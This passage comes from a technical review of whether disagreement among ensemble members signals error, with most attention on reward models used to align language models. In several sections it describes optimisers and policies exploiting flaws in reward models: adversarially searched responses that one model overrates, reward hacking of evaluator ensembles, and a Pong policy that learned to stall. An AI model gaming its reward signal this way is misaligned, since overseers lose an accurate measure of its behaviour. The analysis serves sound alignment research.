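Another possibility is that ensembles do well simply because they contain more parameters. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the filters in a single network, and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy, and found that the larger networks matched the ensembles' uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. The two results are compatible, because a network with twice the filters may be less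 accurate than an ensemble of ten.

Abe and colleagues also found that the members' diversity contributed little to the quality of the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. Diversity was strongly correlated, across inputs, with how much a larger single network improved on a smaller one, even though a single network has no members to disagree. This counts against treating disagreement as a measure of what an ensemble hasn't learned. High disagreement may mark inputs that are hard for networks of that size, where averaging or a larger network would help, and it need not mark the mistakes that remain after averaging.

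A later study by Abe and colleagues, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), used nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers to test whether disagreement between members is valuable in itself. Encouraging disagreement could improve ensembles of small networks, but it harmed ensembles of the large networks that developers mostly use. Discouraging it in large networks often did no damage.

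Training the members of an ensemble to disagree can make its predictions worse. Suppose three networks each give the correct answer a probability of 95%. Their average has a squared error of 0.0025. If training pushes one of them down to 65% to increase diversity, the average falls to 85% and its squared error rises to 0.0225, nine times as much. The variance among the networks rises from zero to 0.02. When all members get an input right, they can only disagree more if some of them get worse. The same risk applies to methods that push the members of a reward ensemble apart, such as the diversity term that Zhai and colleagues added for LoRA adapters.

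### When the rate of disagreement equals the test error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the randomness of training, and counted how often the two copies chose different classes for test images. That rate was surprisingly close to the networks' test error. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so a developer could in principle estimate the error on new, unlabeled data.

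Their explanation depends on a form of calibration. Take a task with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose a share q of all the networks that training could produce choose A for a given input. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Now consider all inputs with this vote share, and let t be the fraction of them for which A is correct. A randomly picked network is wrong with probability

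$$t(1-q) + (1-t)q$$

If t equals q, the two expressions are the same and the votes are calibrated, meaning that when 80% of networks choose A, A is correct 80% of the time. The error and disagreement rates are then both 32%. If A is correct only 60% of the time, the error rate rises to 44%, but the disagreement rate stays at 32% because it depends only on the votes.

The full result needs calibration only in aggregate, so deviations on some inputs can cancel those on others. But Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the condition tends to fail when it matters. They found that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as its disagreement grows, for example on shifted data. Checking the condition on new data requires labels, which would be enough to compute the error directly.

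Even where the disagreement rate equals the error rate, both are averages over a whole dataset. Suppose that on each input 80% of networks choose A, and that A is correct on 80% of inputs. The disagreement rate then predicts the error rate perfectly, but disagreement is the same on every input, so it cannot help anyone find the mistakes.

Human preferences add a problem that datasets with one clear label per photograph largely avoid. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair of a certain kind, and every reward model has learned this. The models all predict A, so they never disagree, but 30% of individual labels contradict them. Even perfect reward models would therefore violate the equality between disagreement and error. Disagreement could at best match the models' error about what the majority prefers, or about the preference probabilities.

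### Disagreement measured directly under shift

McAfee and Barnes tested disagreement itself, using simulations of a warming climate. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to predict the phase of El Niño, a recurring change in tropical Pacific temperatures, up to 24 months ahead. One ensemble learned from the simulated years 1850 to 1949, another from 1850 to 2024, and the third from 1850 to 2098. All three made predictions for the whole period in simulations they had not trained on.

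Errors started to grow in the first half of the 21st century, and disagreement rose with them from about 2040. Both rose most in the two ensembles that had not trained on the warmer future. At lead times beyond about ten months, the individual networks became slightly more confident while their predictions got worse, so disagreement indicated the growing error when the networks' own probabilities did not.

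Disagreement was an imprecise guide to where the errors would be, because it rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific started in, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase. McAfee and Barnes stress that disagreement predicts how much the ensemble improves on its average member, as the error identity requires, and not the size of the error. They also point out that it cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If labellers adopted a new standard for judging the same kinds of response, that change would not make reward models trained on the old labels disagree more.

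The size of the disagreement is easier to study in engineering simulations, because a simulator gives the same answer every time and so the labels contain no noise. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks at NVIDIA to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface from its shape. The training set contained only fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. The test sets contained 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a fairly similar shape, and 100 estates, which have a much blunter rear.

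| Test cars | Rank correlation between spread and error | Coverage of 95% intervals, raw | Coverage after rescaling | Chance that a test car shows more spread than a fastback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks | 0.55 | 68% | 95% | – |
| Notchbacks | 0.55 | 66% | 95% | 56% |
| Estates | 0.56 | 67% | 95% | 88% |

Within a car, the spread was usually larger at points where the error was larger, but the raw intervals were far too narrow. Tangsali and colleagues widened them by multiplying the spread for each predicted quantity by a constant, between 2.6 and 3.4, that they fitted on 100 other fastbacks. Coverage then stayed close to 95% even for the unfamiliar shapes. This is the strongest evidence that disagreement ranks errors usefully and that a developer can correct its scale with a few labelled examples.

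Averaging coverage over all points and quantities obscures a weaker result for pressure. From fastbacks to estates, the typical pressure error grew by 35% while the spread grew by only 11%, so multiplying the spread by a constant can't make it match the error for both body types. The spread also barely distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, at 56% where chance would give 50%.

The results were worst for drag, a single number computed from the pressure and friction over the whole car. Uncertainty tracked error in drag too inconsistently to rank the methods. Tangsali and colleagues note that a bias shared by all the drag predictions causes errors that no uncertainty score can rank. Drag is the quantity in this experiment most like a reward, because it gives each design one score that an engineer would want to optimise.

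### Graph networks that agree while errors grow

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that varying the random seed produces very little disagreement among graph neural networks. These models make predictions about connected items, called nodes, such as the junctions of a road network or the atoms of a molecule. Each layer of the network combines every node's features with those of its neighbours.

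Across the classification datasets, ensembles of five assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct labels than a single network did. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%, and 14% at best. Vieira and colleagues put the usual gain in computer vision at around 20%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. A baseline that always predicted the mean and variance of the training data had a negative log-likelihood of 1.37 (lower is better), compared with 2.51 for a single graph network and 2.39 for the ensemble. The networks predicted the speeds more accurately than the baseline but were far too confident. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the junctions whose speeds were in the training data. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows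 with distance along the roads from the training data, scored 0.98.

To find where the ensembles' small gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept each ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of three regression datasets the score hardly changed, so the gains there came from a more accurate average, and the disagreement between members added almost nothing.

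They also tested shifted data by training on nodes with sparsely connected neighbours and testing on nodes with densely connected ones. The share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36% in a regression task, and average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in a classification task. But the ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3% and 1% respectively. Vieira and colleagues infer that the members still agreed where they should have been much less certain. The small gain is fairly direct evidence of agreement in the classification task, because there it depends on how much the members' probabilities for the correct class differ. It is less direct evidence in the regression task, where the gain also depends on the predicted variances.

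The members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights to make one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, as one would expect if the weights were far apart. Measuring the differences between weights would therefore have overstated the ensemble's diversity.

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on smoothness. Combining each node's features with its neighbours' tends to make predictions for neighbouring nodes similar. They measure this with an energy, the sum over all connections of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the total variance among members satisfies

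$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\big(f(v)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy of any function that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled nodes well to the labelled ones.

In the simplest case, one unlabelled node lies between two labelled nodes with values 0 and 2. A prediction z for the middle node has an energy of z² + (2 − z)², which is lowest at z = 1, where it equals 2. The middle node has two connections, so λ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 2.5, their predictions must stay fairly close to 1, with a variance of at most (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25.

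The bound does not depend on the true value of the middle node. The members agree equally closely whether that value is 1, in which case they are right, or 10, in which case they are off by about 9. Their disagreement stays small in both cases because every member has a built-in bias toward smooth functions.

The bound leaves out the training process, so it cannot explain why a Bayesian graph network scored 1.32 on the traffic data, much better than the ensemble. It also does not apply to reward models, which score text and do not smooth predictions over a graph. A shared pretrained model might similarly restrict the functions that reward models can reach, but that needs separate evidence.

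### Fine-tuned language models

In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) come closer to reward modelling by studying ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text-classification tasks. The models, which include GPT-2, BERT and T5, have between 17 million and 770 million parameters. Heiss and colleagues argue that developers choose settings such as the learning rate without regard to ensemble diversity, so there is no reason to expect an ensemble's members to disagree by the right amount.

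Their method rescales an ensemble after training. For a task with two classes, let gₖ be the difference between member k's outputs for the two, and ḡ the average over members. JUCAL replaces each gₖ with

$$g_k' = \frac{\bar g + c_2\,(g_k - \bar g)}{c_1}$$

where c₁ adjusts how confident every member is and c₂ adjusts how far apart the members are. It chooses both constants to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled held-out examples.

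Suppose two members have gaps of 3 and 1 on one input, and gaps of 2 and 2 on another. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the gaps on the first input become 4 and 0, and the averaged probability falls from 84% to 74%. The gaps on the second input don't change, so the probability stays at 88%. Raising c₂ can therefore lower confidence only where the members disagree, while raising c₁ makes every member less confident on every input. Neither constant can lower confidence specifically on the inputs where all the members share an error.

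Heiss and colleagues report that JUCAL reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also improved how well the ensembles' probabilities ranked examples, while rescaling the averaged prediction did not. But rescaling each member's confidence before averaging also improved the ranking without a separate constant for disagreement, so correcting the disagreement can't be responsible for the whole improvement.

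They also compared ensembles trained on the full datasets with ones trained on a tenth of the data. The rescaled disagreement was substantially lower on the full dataset in all six tasks with up to 50 members, and lower in five of the six with up to five members. The estimate of label noise showed no such trend. This is how epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should behave. However, JUCAL fits its constants on labelled data, so the result does not show that the raw disagreement would behave equally well.

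These ensembles differ from typical reward ensembles in ways that probably help them. A search procedure picked the members from a large pool to minimise the ensemble's loss on validation data, and the pool included models with different architectures and pretraining. Reward ensembles usually consist of copies of one pretrained model. The classification tasks also had a fixed set of classes, and the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples.

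Even when researchers tested on shifted data, they chose the blurred photographs, estate cars or later climate years without regard to the models' mistakes or scores. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning do select responses for their scores, which favours errors that raise the ensemble's average score, including errors that all members share. Disagreement can therefore have a rank correlation of 0.55 with error over ordinary test cases and a much weaker one among the few responses that an optimiser selects.

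## Direct measurements of disagreement against error in reward models

Researchers need a stand-in for the truth to measure a reward model's error directly, because no source supplies true human preferences the way a simulator can supply the true air pressure on a car. Most comparisons have a label from only one person, which is little evidence of whether 60% or 90% of people would make the same choice.

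Gleave and Irving (2022) appear to have been the first to measure disagreement against error in language reward models. Later studies used larger models and different measures, and their results conflict.

### An oracle in place of people

Gleave and Irving used a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons for training. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then sampled new labels from those predictions, so if the oracle gave summary A a 70% chance of winning, the new label was A with probability 70%. They trained the ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these new labels. The new labels were noisy, as human labels are, but the researchers knew the exact probability behind each one.

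For each test comparison, they measured disagreement as the variance of the members' preference probabilities, and error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. If the oracle gives 70%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats when the ensemble gives 60% and more than 0.1 nats when it gives 90%. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two measures, which depends only on how each one orders the comparisons. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

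The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and at most 0.36, with 42 members. It rose modestly with the number of members and with model size, which ranged from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving say that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in error (0.36 squared), but that figure is for the variance in the ranks of the errors, not in their sizes.

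These correlations may be easier to judge as success rates. If someone picks two test comparisons at random and guesses that the one with more disagreement has the larger error, the guess will be right about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 58% at 0.25, compared with 50% by chance. These figures assume that the two measures follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling. On the same assumption, the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would contain about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors. Disagreement would therefore give a developer some help in choosing cases for people to review, but reviewing only that tenth would miss most of the largest errors.

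The test measures error against the oracle, which is itself a reward model, rather than against human judgments. The reward models that Gleave and Irving trained on all the human data agreed with labellers on only 61% to 65% of test comparisons, partly because people disagree with one another. If the labellers had favoured copied opening sentences and the oracle had learned to do the same, an ensemble with that preference would have no error in this test.

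### What a perfect ensemble would score

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because a very uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Take two comparisons where the errors in the predicted reward gap are normally distributed around zero, and let the standard deviation of the first error be k times that of the second. The chance that the first error turns out larger is

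$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$$

This is 63% for k = 1.5, 70% for k = 2 and 87% for k = 5.

A success rate of 62% could therefore mean either that the real uncertainty varies a lot between comparisons and the ensemble measures it badly, or that it varies little and the ensemble measures it fairly well. Gleave and Irving favour the first explanation, but they acknowledge that judging summaries is a narrow task, which makes the second more plausible than it would be for open-ended conversation. The correlation alone can't show which is right, but grouping comparisons by ensemble disagreement and comparing the groups' average error would help, since luck averages out within a group.

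Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the rise between 3 and 42 members and suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. That looks optimistic, because 42 members probably already provide most of the gain available from reducing noise in the standard deviation of the predictions. On the earlier assumption of independent normal draws, that standard deviation is typically off by only about 11% with 42 members.

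### The active-learning test

Gleave and Irving ran the oracle experiment to explain a disappointing result. They had first tried to use disagreement to choose which comparisons to have humans label. They hid the labels of the Reddit comparisons, then repeatedly drew 16 at random, used a selection rule to pick one and revealed its label, until the 417-million-parameter model had 4,096 labels.

Three rules for choosing comparisons were tested against random choice. The first picked the comparison with the highest variance among the ensemble members' predicted probabilities. The second, Thompson sampling, picked a random member and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. The third, uncertainty sampling, needed no ensemble and took the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Over five training seeds, no rule gave significantly better accuracy than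 random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

Gleave and Irving explain well why uncertainty sampling failed. A prediction near 50% often means that people are divided, so another label for that pair is mostly noise. The variance rule was supposed to avoid this by measuring only epistemic uncertainty. It also failed, possibly because the ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty badly, because variance is the wrong acquisition rule, or because all the comparisons are about equally informative.

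Gleave and Irving blame the uncertainty estimates for active learning's weak results. They cite the estimates' low correlation with error and the earlier success of Christiano and colleagues, whose similar rule helped in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. But the correlation would also be low if the comparisons were about equally informative, so it doesn't rule that explanation out. The setup may also understate what active learning can do, because it only allowed a choice among existing pairs of summaries. Gleave and Irving point out that newly written pairs might teach the model more.

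### Whether the members are too alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. They conjecture that fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has learned, but that this also leaves the members little room to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining in some other way.

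Their experiments test only parts of this explanation. Training members on bootstrap samples should make them less alike, and the correlation was usually slightly higher with bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Changing the number of members and the size of the model had modest effects. They never tried separately pretrained members, which would have tested the explanation directly. Eisenstein and colleagues later built such ensembles, but evaluated them mainly on their robustness to optimisation.

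Greater similarity between ensemble members would not by itself lower the rank correlation between disagreement and error. If every member moved nine tenths of the way towards the ensemble's average, disagreement would shrink by the same proportion on every comparison, and the order of the comparisons would stay the same. The hypothesis therefore requires the shared starting point to reduce disagreement by different proportions on different comparisons, or to give the members errors in common.

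Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the split between shared and independent error, described earlier, in terms of correlation. Let K reward models have errors with mean zero and variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between one model's error and another's. If the models' scores have no offsets relative to one another, then

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{squared error of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right)$$

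where disagreement is the variance among the models. For five models:

| Variance of each model's error | Correlation between models' errors | Expected disagreement | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

From the first row to the second, each model's errors get larger, and disagreement and error rise together. From the first row to the third, the models' errors become more alike, so disagreement falls while the error of their average rises. Ranking test comparisons by disagreement will therefore match their ranking by error if they differ mainly in how large the errors are, but will tend to reverse it if they differ mainly in how much the models share their errors. A weak positive correlation like the one in the oracle test could come from a mixture of the two. Nothing in the training of a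 reward model determines the mixture, which may be why results from one dataset carry over so poorly to another.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone are not enough to identify the error that the models share. If five models all overrate a response by two points, their scores are the same as those five accurate models would give a response that is two points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgement, an exact check of the answer or a gold reward model.

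When researchers measure each model's error by subtracting the score of an imperfect gold model, the gold model's mistakes enter every measured error equally. These mistakes look like error the models share, but they don't change the models' disagreement. In the first row of the table, a gold model with independent noise of variance 0.5 would raise the measured error of the average from 0.36 to 0.86. This noise would tend to weaken any measured correlation between disagreement and error. The oracle test avoids the problem because the oracle generated the training labels, so its predictions are correct by construction. For other settings, Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the errors against each of two gold models with independent errors and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements. This cancels the gold models' noise on average.

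In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten reward models built from the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave widely varying scores. This variation doesn't refute the limited-diversity hypothesis, because constant offsets between the models could account for it. The paper then models each estimated reward as the true reward plus independent noise, which leaves out shared error, the main concern about fine-tuned ensembles.

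### A calibrated average with uninformative disagreement

The ensembles' averaged predictions were a much better measure of uncertainty than their disagreement. Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often the model agreed with the human label. The two matched well on the Reddit summaries and fairly well on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries that were unlike the training data. Larger models and more training data improved the match.

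Calibration tests only the average prediction, so this does not support disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. As the earlier decomposition of variance shows, two ensembles can make the same average prediction while their members disagree by very different amounts.

A calibration test gives both ensembles the same result because it checks only the total uncertainty, not how the ensemble divides it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Randomly shuffling the disagreement among all comparisons with the same average prediction would destroy any link between disagreement and error, but it would not change the calibration diagram.

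### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, is a much broader study. It compares the methods described earlier: an ensemble of heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 that had already learned to score responses from about 26 million comparisons. The researchers took training data from three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback and then tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

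From the reward intervals for two responses, *RewardUQ* computes the highest and lowest plausible probability that people prefer one to the other. It then groups the upper bounds into M bins and defines a bound-calibration error:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average upper bound}_m,\; 0\big)$$

where |B_m| is the number of comparisons in bin m and n is the total. The lower bounds give the same value by symmetry. If people choose the response 80% of the time in some bin, an average upper bound of 85% adds nothing to the error, and neither does one of 100%. The error is one-sided, so a method could get a perfect result by making every interval so wide that it covers all probabilities from 0 to 100%. A low value rules out intervals that are too narrow on average within a bin. It doesn't show that the wide intervals are in the right places.

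The ranking score is the only part of the evaluation that tests this. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and C_T and C_F the numbers of confident ones among them. The score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_T}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F+\alpha T}$$

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident incorrect ones, divided by the total number of comparisons. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 so that accuracy also has some effect on the score.

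Intervals can score well without containing any information about uncertainty. Take a reward model that gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and let 500 of its correct predictions and 50 of its incorrect ones have a large reward gap:

| Intervals | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited width | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero width | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
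| Same moderate width for every response | 500 | 50 | 0.46 |

The zero-width model assigns zero uncertainty to every prediction and still scores 0.40, purely because of its accuracy. With 900 correct comparisons, it would score 0.62. In the last row, every response has the same uncertainty, so the intervals separate whenever the reward gap is large enough. Predictions with large gaps are more often correct, so the score improves even though the uncertainty doesn't vary. An ensemble's ranking score would have to beat that of constant-width intervals around the same predictions to show that its disagreement is informative. *RewardUQ* reports neither this baseline nor a direct correlation between uncertainty and error.

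The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of heads when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Both methods that freeze the language model did much better on Skywork models than on general-purpose Qwen3 models. On the Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which change the language model during training. Larger models also scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. *RewardUQ* attributes the shrinking gains to larger models being more overconfident.

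Starting from the Skywork models increased the share of predictions that were both confident and correct. It also made the predictions more accurate, so part of the benefit would appear even if the intervals were useless. The advice to start from a model already trained to judge responses is still sound, but the results don't establish that the intervals from its ensembles better indicate which predictions are wrong.

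The success of frozen models is weak evidence against the limited-diversity hypothesis. An ensemble of heads shares every layer of the language model, so its members have more in common than those of a LoRA ensemble. If a shared representation were always the main obstacle, a better starting model shouldn't help such an ensemble so much. The evidence is weak because the ranking score combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

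Most of the methods were reasonably calibrated on RewardBench, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.10 and a bound-calibration error below 0.04. One exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound-calibration error rose sharply because the intervals were too narrow. In this case, using a larger model did not make the uncertainty estimates more reliable.

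### Discarding the responses on which models diverge

Lou and colleagues tested disagreement as a developer might use it, by discarding uncertain responses and checking whether predictions for the rest were more accurate. Their uncertainty-aware reward model, URM, has eight billion parameters and learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, it predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs trained with different random seeds, initial weights for the new layer, and batches of data. The researchers measured disagreement as the largest difference between any two members' rewards for the same response.

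On 2,000 held-out prompts, predictions with low disagreement were more accurate than those with high disagreement, so discarding uncertain responses made the remaining predictions more reliable. Filtering by the variance that a single URM predicts also worked, so the benefit doesn't require an ensemble.

This result is more encouraging than that of the oracle test, but the test is easier to pass. Accuracy depends on which response people chose, so it can rise because the filter removes pairs on which people are divided, even if the model's error is no smaller on the remaining pairs. Discarding the pairs with the smallest reward gaps would probably also raise accuracy, and it needs only one ordinary reward model. Filtering by disagreement would have to raise accuracy more than that to justify training three models.

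How URM learns its variance affects whether the variance means anything. One version draws a sample from the predicted distribution and trains on the squared difference from the rating R. If the prediction has mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected loss is

$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

which is lowest when s is zero, however noisy the ratings are. In practice, the predicted spread shrank to around 0.01. This version did better on RewardBench, at 92.9 compared with 91.7 for one trained by maximum likelihood, but Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version to study uncertainty because its variances remained meaningful. Choosing a reward model for accuracy alone would have led to the worse uncertainty estimates.

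They then trained language models using the variance predicted by a single URM as the measure of uncertainty, so these results are not evidence about ensemble disagreement. With reinforcement learning and no penalty for uncertain responses, the trained model beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Penalising responses above a suitable uncertainty threshold raised the win rate. A similar filter helped when they ranked responses to make new training pairs for DPO.

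### Conflicting results on unfamiliar inputs

Lou and colleagues also checked whether their ensemble disagrees more about unfamiliar inputs. For these they used multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 21343 × 39414, which the models had not learned to judge. The ensemble disagreed much more on these problems than on conversations from the training data. This does not show whether it also disagrees more when its rewards are wrong. The three sample answers they print are all correct, so a high reward for them would not be a mistake. Multiplication problems also look so different from ordinary conversations that a much simpler detector might separate the two.

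Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found nearly the opposite. They trained five reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons from four public datasets. The standard deviation of the five scores was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. Averaging the scores still gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, 84.8% compared with 82.9% for a single model. The ensemble was a baseline for the paper's own method, which did show higher uncertainty on the unfamiliar datasets.

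The additive constants described earlier may explain the conflict. Lou and colleagues trained on ratings, which fix these constants, while Sun and colleagues trained on comparisons, which leave them undetermined. When the constants differ between models, they add to the spread of scores on both familiar and unfamiliar data, which can hide a real difference between the two. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, but a simple test would be to measure the spread of reward gaps instead of individual scores.

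Sun and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the training labels and found that the ensemble's spread did not follow the amount of noise. They count this as a failure of ensembles, but it is a smaller one than it seems, because label noise is aleatoric and should bring the members' average prediction closer to 50% rather than make them disagree.

### Disagreement that an optimiser seeks out

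In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) relabelled a preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. They trained two eight-billion-parameter reward models on the relabelled data, changing only the order of the data, and measured how much the two disagreed on two very different sets of responses. On one set, ordinary responses from a language model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05.

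They then trained a second language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other scored low. For these responses, the correlation was −0.70, so the ones with the most disagreement were usually the worst. On test prompts, every response they selected from this search scored above average on the first reward model but far below average on the gold model.

These correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.36 from the oracle test, because they relate disagreement to the quality of a response rather than to error. Both models can score a bad response accurately. The measure of disagreement also appears to be a signed gap (the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's) rather than a plain spread.

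The contrast arises partly because the gap is signed. On ordinary responses, both scores tend to rise with quality, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the information about quality. The search keeps the first model's score high, so a larger gap mostly means a lower score from the second model. If the second model scores these responses accurately, the gap will track their quality closely. Since the first model's score is always high here, a low gold score also means a large error by that model. The strong correlation is therefore evidence that the second model gives low scores to many responses that the first overrates.

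Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful warning when very high but gives little information when low, and that penalising it throughout training might mostly add noise. That would also fit the modest correlation in the oracle test, where few comparisons may have had very high disagreement. But their search can only find mistakes that the two reward models do not share, because a response that both overrate by the same amount produces no large gap.

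## Evidence from choosing which comparisons to label

If disagreement among reward models shows what they haven't yet learned, labeling the pairs they disagree on most should improve them more than labeling random pairs. Researchers can test this by training some reward models on comparisons chosen by disagreement and others on the same number of random comparisons, then checking which perform better. This doesn't require measuring the error on any particular pair. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing by disagreement in their test on summaries, but several studies of simulated robots have found one.

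### How much the test can detect

Disagreement can fail this test even if it measures uncertainty well. When all the available pairs are about equally informative, no acquisition rule can do much better than random choice.

Suppose the amount that a label teaches has a mean of 1 across pairs and a standard deviation of s. A rule scores 16 random candidates and picks the highest, as in Gleave and Irving's test, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with what each label would teach. If both quantities are normally distributed, the chosen label teaches on average

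$$1 + 1.77\,\rho\,s$$

where 1.77 is the average maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variation between pairs (s) | Perfect estimate (ρ = 1) | Weak estimate (ρ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.32 |

A weak uncertainty estimate helps more when the pairs vary than a perfect one does when they are similar. A gain of 6% would also be hard to detect in a handful of training runs, so a null result is weak evidence about the estimate's quality unless we know how much the pairs vary.

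A positive result is also ambiguous, because an acquisition rule might help by avoiding pairs of nearly identical behaviour or by spreading the labels over more kinds of behaviour, and a rule can do both without an ensemble. It therefore matters what the researchers compared the rule with besides random choice. One useful comparison is an entropy rule, which needs only one model and picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. Another is a coverage rule, which ignores the predictions and picks pairs that are as different from one another as possible.

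Most of the robot studies also judge a rule by the final policy rather than the reward model. Christiano and colleagues and *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from comparisons, both say the ideal criterion is the expected value of information, meaning how much a label would improve the resulting behaviour. A label that shows which of two terrible behaviours is worse makes the reward model more accurate but may not change the policy. The policy's score also depends on chance in reinforcement learning, which is unrelated to the choice of labels.

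### The original rule and its mixed results

Modern work on disagreement in preference learning largely follows Christiano and colleagues. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. To choose the pairs, they drew ten times as many candidates as they needed, had three reward networks predict the preferred clip in each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

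They call this rule "a crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. They tested it in experiments that removed one part of the system at a time, using synthetic labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. They ran each version five times with 700 labels on the robot tasks and three times with 5,500 labels on the Atari games.

One version kept the ensemble but chose pairs at random, so comparing it with the full system isolates the effect of choosing pairs by disagreement. Another version had only one reward network and also chose pairs at random, because disagreement can't be measured with a single network. Comparing that version with the full system gives only weak evidence about disagreement, since any difference could come from the choice of pairs or from averaging the networks' rewards.

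The timing of the labels also made a large difference. In a third version, all the labels were collected at the start of training, before the policy changed. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. In the full system, even random pairs come from the policy's recent behaviour, so they already include much of what the reward model hasn't seen, and there is less to gain from choosing pairs by disagreement.

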